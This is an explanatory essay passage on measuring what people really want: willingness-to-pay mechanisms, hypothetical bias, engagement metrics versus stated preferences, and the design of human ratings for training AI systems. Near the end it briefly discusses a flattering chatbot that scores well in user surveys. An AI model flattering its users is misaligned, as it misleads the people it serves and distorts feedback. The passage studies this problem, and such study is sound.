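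Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is probably more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. They offer this as a conjecture, because they have no formal definition of a sensible account.

The logistic choice rule has the same problem. In the earlier example, 57% of people chose A in one context and 33% in the other. Averaging the two results suggested that people valued B more, but this assumed that the contexts pushed equally hard in opposite directions. The percentages would be the same if the first context was neutral and only the second pushed people towards B. In that case, 57% would be the accurate figure, and people would value A more.

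Sometimes it helps to know how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and stays in, although her opponent Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She may want to win money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If we could see that she considered only the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob, and we can't learn that from her behaviour in this one hand.

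Inferring preferences therefore requires assumptions about how people choose. If people always choose what they want most, researchers can infer their preferences by observing them in enough situations, apart from the scale used to measure them. If people make random errors but are more likely to choose better options, as the logistic choice rule without its context term assumes, researchers can estimate their preferences from how often they choose each option. Goldin and Reck's assumption that consistent people choose what they want is weaker, so researchers can infer less from it. Researchers can also model a particular bias, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate it together with the preferences. Each method gives the wrong answer if people make mistakes that it doesn't allow for.

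Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a mistake and observation alone can't establish them. The theorem applies equally to someone who has latent preferences, so it isn't evidence against them. People often agree about when others are acting irrationally, from which Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some normative assumptions. These shared assumptions rule out the idea that the tea drinker secretly wants coffee, but they help less in deciding what the mug is worth to people. It is worth about $3 if owning it makes them ask too much, and about $7 if they undervalue what they don't yet own.

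## Which methods bring reports closer to what people want?

Researchers can't directly compare a report with a latent preference, but they can often tell which source of error a method removes. Paying people according to their answers discourages careless replies and bluffing. A list experiment protects people with something to hide, but its results are noisier. Neither method helps much if the person had no preference before being asked.

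### Making answers cost something

Someone who says she would pay $10 for a mug loses nothing if that isn't true. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that gives her a reason to state the true amount. Grether and Plott used a selling version of it for their bets. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes the buying version. The buyer states the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. She must buy the mug at that price if it is no higher than her bid, and can't buy it otherwise.

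Suppose the mug is worth $6 to her, and the price is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from $1 to $10.

| Her bid | Prices at which she buys | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1 to $4 | $1.40 |
| $6 | $1 to $6 | $1.50 |
| $8 | $1 to $8 | $1.20 |

If she bids $4 and the price is $5, she misses a purchase that would have left her a dollar better off. If she bids $8, she sometimes has to pay $7 or $8 for something worth $6 to her. No bid does better than $6, because her bid decides whether she buys but has no effect on the price.

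This works only if people understand the rules. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) tried to measure a preference they already knew, and got the wrong answer because some participants had misunderstood the task. In *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated their results. One proposed explanation is that people confuse the procedure with an auction in which the winner pays her own bid. A buyer who believed that would bid $3 for the $6 mug, because she would think that winning three times in ten and saving $3 each time gave her the best average gain. The researcher would then record $3, half of what the mug was worth to her.

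Better instructions might correct that mistake, but they would not remove every effect of context. People tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, as the students with the coffee mugs did. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) found that this gap remained among people who clearly understood the procedure. If a student values a mug at $7 when she owns it and $3 when she doesn't, her best strategy is to state each figure honestly. The preference reversals between bets also persisted when real money was at stake.

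Real stakes may weaken some other context effects. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that arbitrary numbers influenced prices only when people weren't really buying. That fits the weak anchoring in later studies, though the original experiment with social security numbers included some real purchases.

People also have to believe the stakes are real. *An integrated field method combining auction elicitation, health information, sensory tasting* describes a rice auction in which the researchers waived payment after everyone had bid, because handling cash was difficult. Participants may have expected to pay when they bid, but nobody asked them whether they did. The researchers therefore don't treat the bids as an upper or lower limit on what people would have paid.

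### The gap between saying and paying

Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias. Across 77 studies of consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The gap was wider for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people find harder to evaluate.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods of measuring what people would pay overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. In indirect methods, people choose between products that differ in price and other features, much as they would in a shop, and researchers calculate the value of each feature from the choices. Some pricing textbooks recommend these methods and warn against asking people directly.

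Other reviews found larger gaps. Foster and Burrows found a median gap of 39% across 77 studies. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons and found that stated amounts were 3.2 times actual payments on a simple average, but 1.79 times when the results were pooled statistically. Individual ratios ranged from 0.7 to 11.8, so a few extreme studies probably raised the simple average.

The gap varies too much for a single discount to correct every survey. If people would really pay $100, dividing their answers by 1.21 gives the right figure when they say $121, but leaves the estimate at $148 when they say $179. Sometimes no correction is needed. In *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* (Aoki and Akai, 2022), people in Japan chose between mandarin oranges with different prices and carbon footprints. In the laboratory, they valued each gram of avoided emissions at 0.53 yen when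 they really bought the oranges and 0.52 yen when the choice was hypothetical.

Researchers can also use a "cheap talk" script, which costs less than real payment and warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that such scripts lowered stated values by about 20%. A lower answer isn't always more accurate, because the warning also tells people that the researcher expects lower answers. But the scripts had more effect where the gap between stated and actual payments was larger, which suggests that people weren't only responding to that expectation. The scripts worked better when people were reminded of their budget or of other things they could buy.

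*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), an earlier review of 131 studies, found that asking people how certain they are of their answer also helped, as did stressing that their answers matter. The second technique cut the gap by 95%, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*. That figure comes from comparing many studies that also differed in other ways, so a new survey may not achieve it. But Foster and Burrows thought the research they reviewed had produced no reliable way to eliminate the bias.

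### Valuing things that nobody sells

The size of this gap matters most when there is no market price to check the answers against. In contingent valuation, researchers ask people what they would pay for something like a clean coastline, as Brouwer did for the North Sea. Governments use the answers to weigh environmental damage against other costs. Researchers can't always infer these values from behaviour instead, because someone may care about a coast she never visits and spends nothing on.

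*Explaining Disparities between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values* describes a "lively and extended debate" over hypothetical bias in such surveys. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, a US government agency asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the surveys were reliable. The panel concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. The economist Jerry Hausman argued in 2012 that the method was hopeless, partly because people often say they would pay about as much to protect a little as to protect a lot.

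The panel recommended asking people to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost. Suppose a programme would add $40 to everyone's taxes if most people approved it. A person does best to vote yes if she values it at $60 and no if she values it at $30. If the survey instead asks how much she would pay, a supporter who doubts she will receive a bill might say $500 to help the programme go ahead. A vote removes that reason to exaggerate, provided people believe their votes could affect the decision and they would have to pay the tax.

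Real payments can also be a poor benchmark for public goods. Someone who values the programme at $60 may donate nothing and hope that others will pay for it. Part of the gap between survey answers and donations would then come from people giving less than the programme is worth to them. Even a vote with real consequences can't show that people had a value for the coastline before the survey described it to them.

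### Watching what people do

Clicks and viewing time come from real decisions, and online platforms can record them for everyone. But people don't always do what they would choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

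They model a platform's user as two decision makers. An impulsive side moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A reflective side cares about whether the time is well spent, and decides whether to open the app at all. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
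- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

At first the reflective side wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. After the reflective side has had enough, impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. Therefore:

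Average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

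Visits that average eight items can therefore bring a large benefit or none, and the platform can't tell which from their length. If p rises above 0.8, the expected benefit becomes negative and the user stops coming. If a platform kept making its content more moreish, visits would grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with zero benefit.

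Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If v = 2 + p, the benefit grows from 4 to a peak of 5 when p is 0.5. Viewing time is a good guide to benefit only up to that point, because visits then keep getting longer, up to about 11.5 items, while the benefit falls to zero.

The problem arises in this model even though the platform wants to make its users happy. It depends on treating the reflective side's wishes as the user's real preference, a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour. If the guest overeats from every bowl, looking for choices that stay the same across frames would not help either.

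*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, which it chose by predicting engagement such as replies and reposts. The other was the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

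Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political posts expressed much more anger than the ones in the recent set (0.75 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with posts in order of date. Engagement was therefore somewhat informative about what users wanted to see, but misleading about politics.

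The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten posts each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's feed. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Each user's ten posts came from a pool of only about 20, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so a full-scale version might behave differently. Users may also have said they didn't want some angry posts because wanting them looks bad.

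Some kinds of behaviour seem to be better evidence of what people want than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition and caring, and compared their answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict slightly with those values, with a correlation of −0.15.

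People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies did not, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people who argue with posts are therefore shown more posts they will argue with. They haven't tested this directly, and only 149 people supplied the individual engagement data. Personal values are also an imperfect measure of what someone wants to read, since a person who values kindness may want to know about cruelty.

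### Asking better questions

One of several inexpensive ways to reduce survey error is to average the answers to a statement and its opposite, as Hill and Roberts proposed. People's tendency to agree with statements caused an error of 5 to 15 percentage points in the surveys on false and conspiratorial claims, and averaging should remove most of it.

Randomising the order of questions stops one order from deciding the result, but the average can be hard to interpret. Support for legal abortion in the German sample was 80% or 60%, depending on the order, so a survey that randomised the order would report about 70%. That figure is useful for tracking opinion over time, but if the earlier question changes how people understand the later one, it is an average of answers to two different questions.

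Repeating a question reduces random error. In Jenke and King's surveys, 23% of people changed their answer to a two-option question when they saw it again. If everyone is equally likely to make an error, and errors are independent, that implies a 13% chance of error in each answer. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut it to 5%. The gain is smaller if people remember what they said, and repetition doesn't reduce systematic bias. Repeating questions can still help researchers identify answers too inconsistent to rely on, as in the tests on AI ratings.

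Extra time helps people who would otherwise rush. In Jenke and King's experiment, it cut the share of people who changed their choice from about half to 22%, but time beyond about ten seconds brought no further gains. Zaller and Feldman prompted people to describe their thoughts before answering, but found no clear improvement. These results offer little evidence that longer reflection settles a mixed opinion.

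### Redesigning the rating of AI answers

Arena's adjustment for style corrects votes after people have cast them. A developer can also try to prevent the errors by changing the task, for example by asking about accuracy separately so that a pleasant tone can't make up for a false claim. But a separate question isn't enough if the same rater answers it from a general impression. Hosking's workers marked factual errors as a separate task, and they still missed more of them in assertive answers.

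It would be safer to have someone with sources and enough time check the facts, then give the result to the people who judge usefulness. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the type of confidence cue stopped mattering once people knew whether the answer was correct. The developer would still have to decide how much usefulness could make up for a small mistake.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) splits up the judgment in a similar way for AI agents that write messages on a user's behalf. Annotators compared two messages and marked whether each revealed sensitive information and whether it left out anything relevant. They also chose the better message and explained why. They submitted these answers before seeing an AI-written list of the information in each message, which noted what appeared in only one. They could then revise their answers.

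This order should reduce the problem that Schroeder and colleagues found, where people adopted most of an AI model's labels if they saw them first. The list also didn't mark which disclosures were inappropriate, but it could still influence people by drawing their attention to some details and not others. Researchers can measure that influence if they keep both the first and the revised answers, and checking a sample of the revisions would show whether they were corrections.

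Some separate questions worked better than others. Two annotators agreed on which message was better 78.1% of the time, on whether a message leaked information 78.4% of the time, and on whether it omitted something relevant 75.8% of the time. But they marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting anything. Two people who each marked that share at random would agree about 72% of the time, so agreement on omissions was barely better than chance. Annotators hadn't seen the emails and files the agent had read, so they could usually notice an omission only when the other message included the missing detail. Tamber and colleagues point out that the majority verdict on omissions was more reliable than this agreement suggests.

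Developers can also ask for feedback later, when users know how the advice turned out. This could partly correct for flattery's short-term appeal, but it would bias the results if unhappy users have left. Suppose 100 people use a flattering chatbot and 100 use a frank one. A month later, 60 still use the flattering one, and 48 of them (80%) are satisfied. Of the 90 who still use the frank one, 63 (70%) are satisfied. The flattering chatbot would score higher in a survey of current users, although it satisfied fewer of the people who started with it. To avoid this bias, the developer would need to contact everyone who started, including those who had stopped.

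Counting return visits would avoid the need for a survey, but in Kleinberg's model the count doesn't show how much people benefit. People in the model return whenever they expect any benefit, so a visit worth 1 counts the same as a visit worth 8.

### Training people to judge as the algorithm assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's judgments fit a formula, whereas developers usually try to fit the formula to people. Participants learned a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short clips, and an algorithm estimated the scoring rules from their choices.

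The result depends on how people judge which clip is better. Suppose a vehicle starts five moves from its destination. In the first clip, it makes three moves away and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. In the second, it makes three moves towards the destination, for a score of −3. The second clip shows better driving despite its lower score, because if both vehicles then went straight to the destination, the first would finish with 41 points and the second with 45. An algorithm that assumes people compare the scores so far will draw the wrong conclusion if they are judging the driving.

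The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use a particular standard. Displaying the relevant number beside each clip worked for both standards, with about 40 people in each group. This isn't practical outside an experiment, because the developer would already have to know the scoring rules. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves also worked in the same game, with 10 people in each group. When people applied the training to a new game, their judgments shifted towards the score so far but not towards the quality of the driving. Calculating the quality of the driving may have been too tiring, and untrained people were already close to that standard.

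The simplest method was to change the question. One group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift towards judging paths by the score so far, but the question about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one standard for judging paths significantly moved people towards a different one.

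When people followed the intended standard more closely, the algorithm did not always learn better scoring rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved what the algorithm learned, but their results include an exception. People trained to judge by the score so far did so more consistently than untrained people, yet the algorithm learned worse scoring rules from their choices. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of that standard, since choices based on the score so far may not be enough to identify the right rules.

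Such training can reveal an existing preference or create a new one, depending on what it changes. In the game, everyone had already learned the same scoring rules, and the training left them unchanged. It taught people how to express those rules, which was more like agreeing on a unit of measurement than changing what they wanted. The researchers could also check the result because they knew the true rules. But the participants had no preferences of their own about coins and destinations, so the experiment can't show what would happen to people who did.

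With real preferences, a developer could train two groups to use different standards, interpret each group's choices with the matching formula, and compare the resulting rankings of possible behaviours. If the rankings matched, the groups probably expressed the same preference in two ways. If they differed even with plenty of data, the training might have changed what people took into account.

That could easily happen with the man who left a friend out of his birthday dinner. He might pick the reply that reassures him when asked which has the better immediate outcome, but the one that suggests an apology when asked which reflects better judgment. Even if he answered both questions honestly and consistently, a chatbot trained on his first answer would treat him quite differently from one trained on his second.
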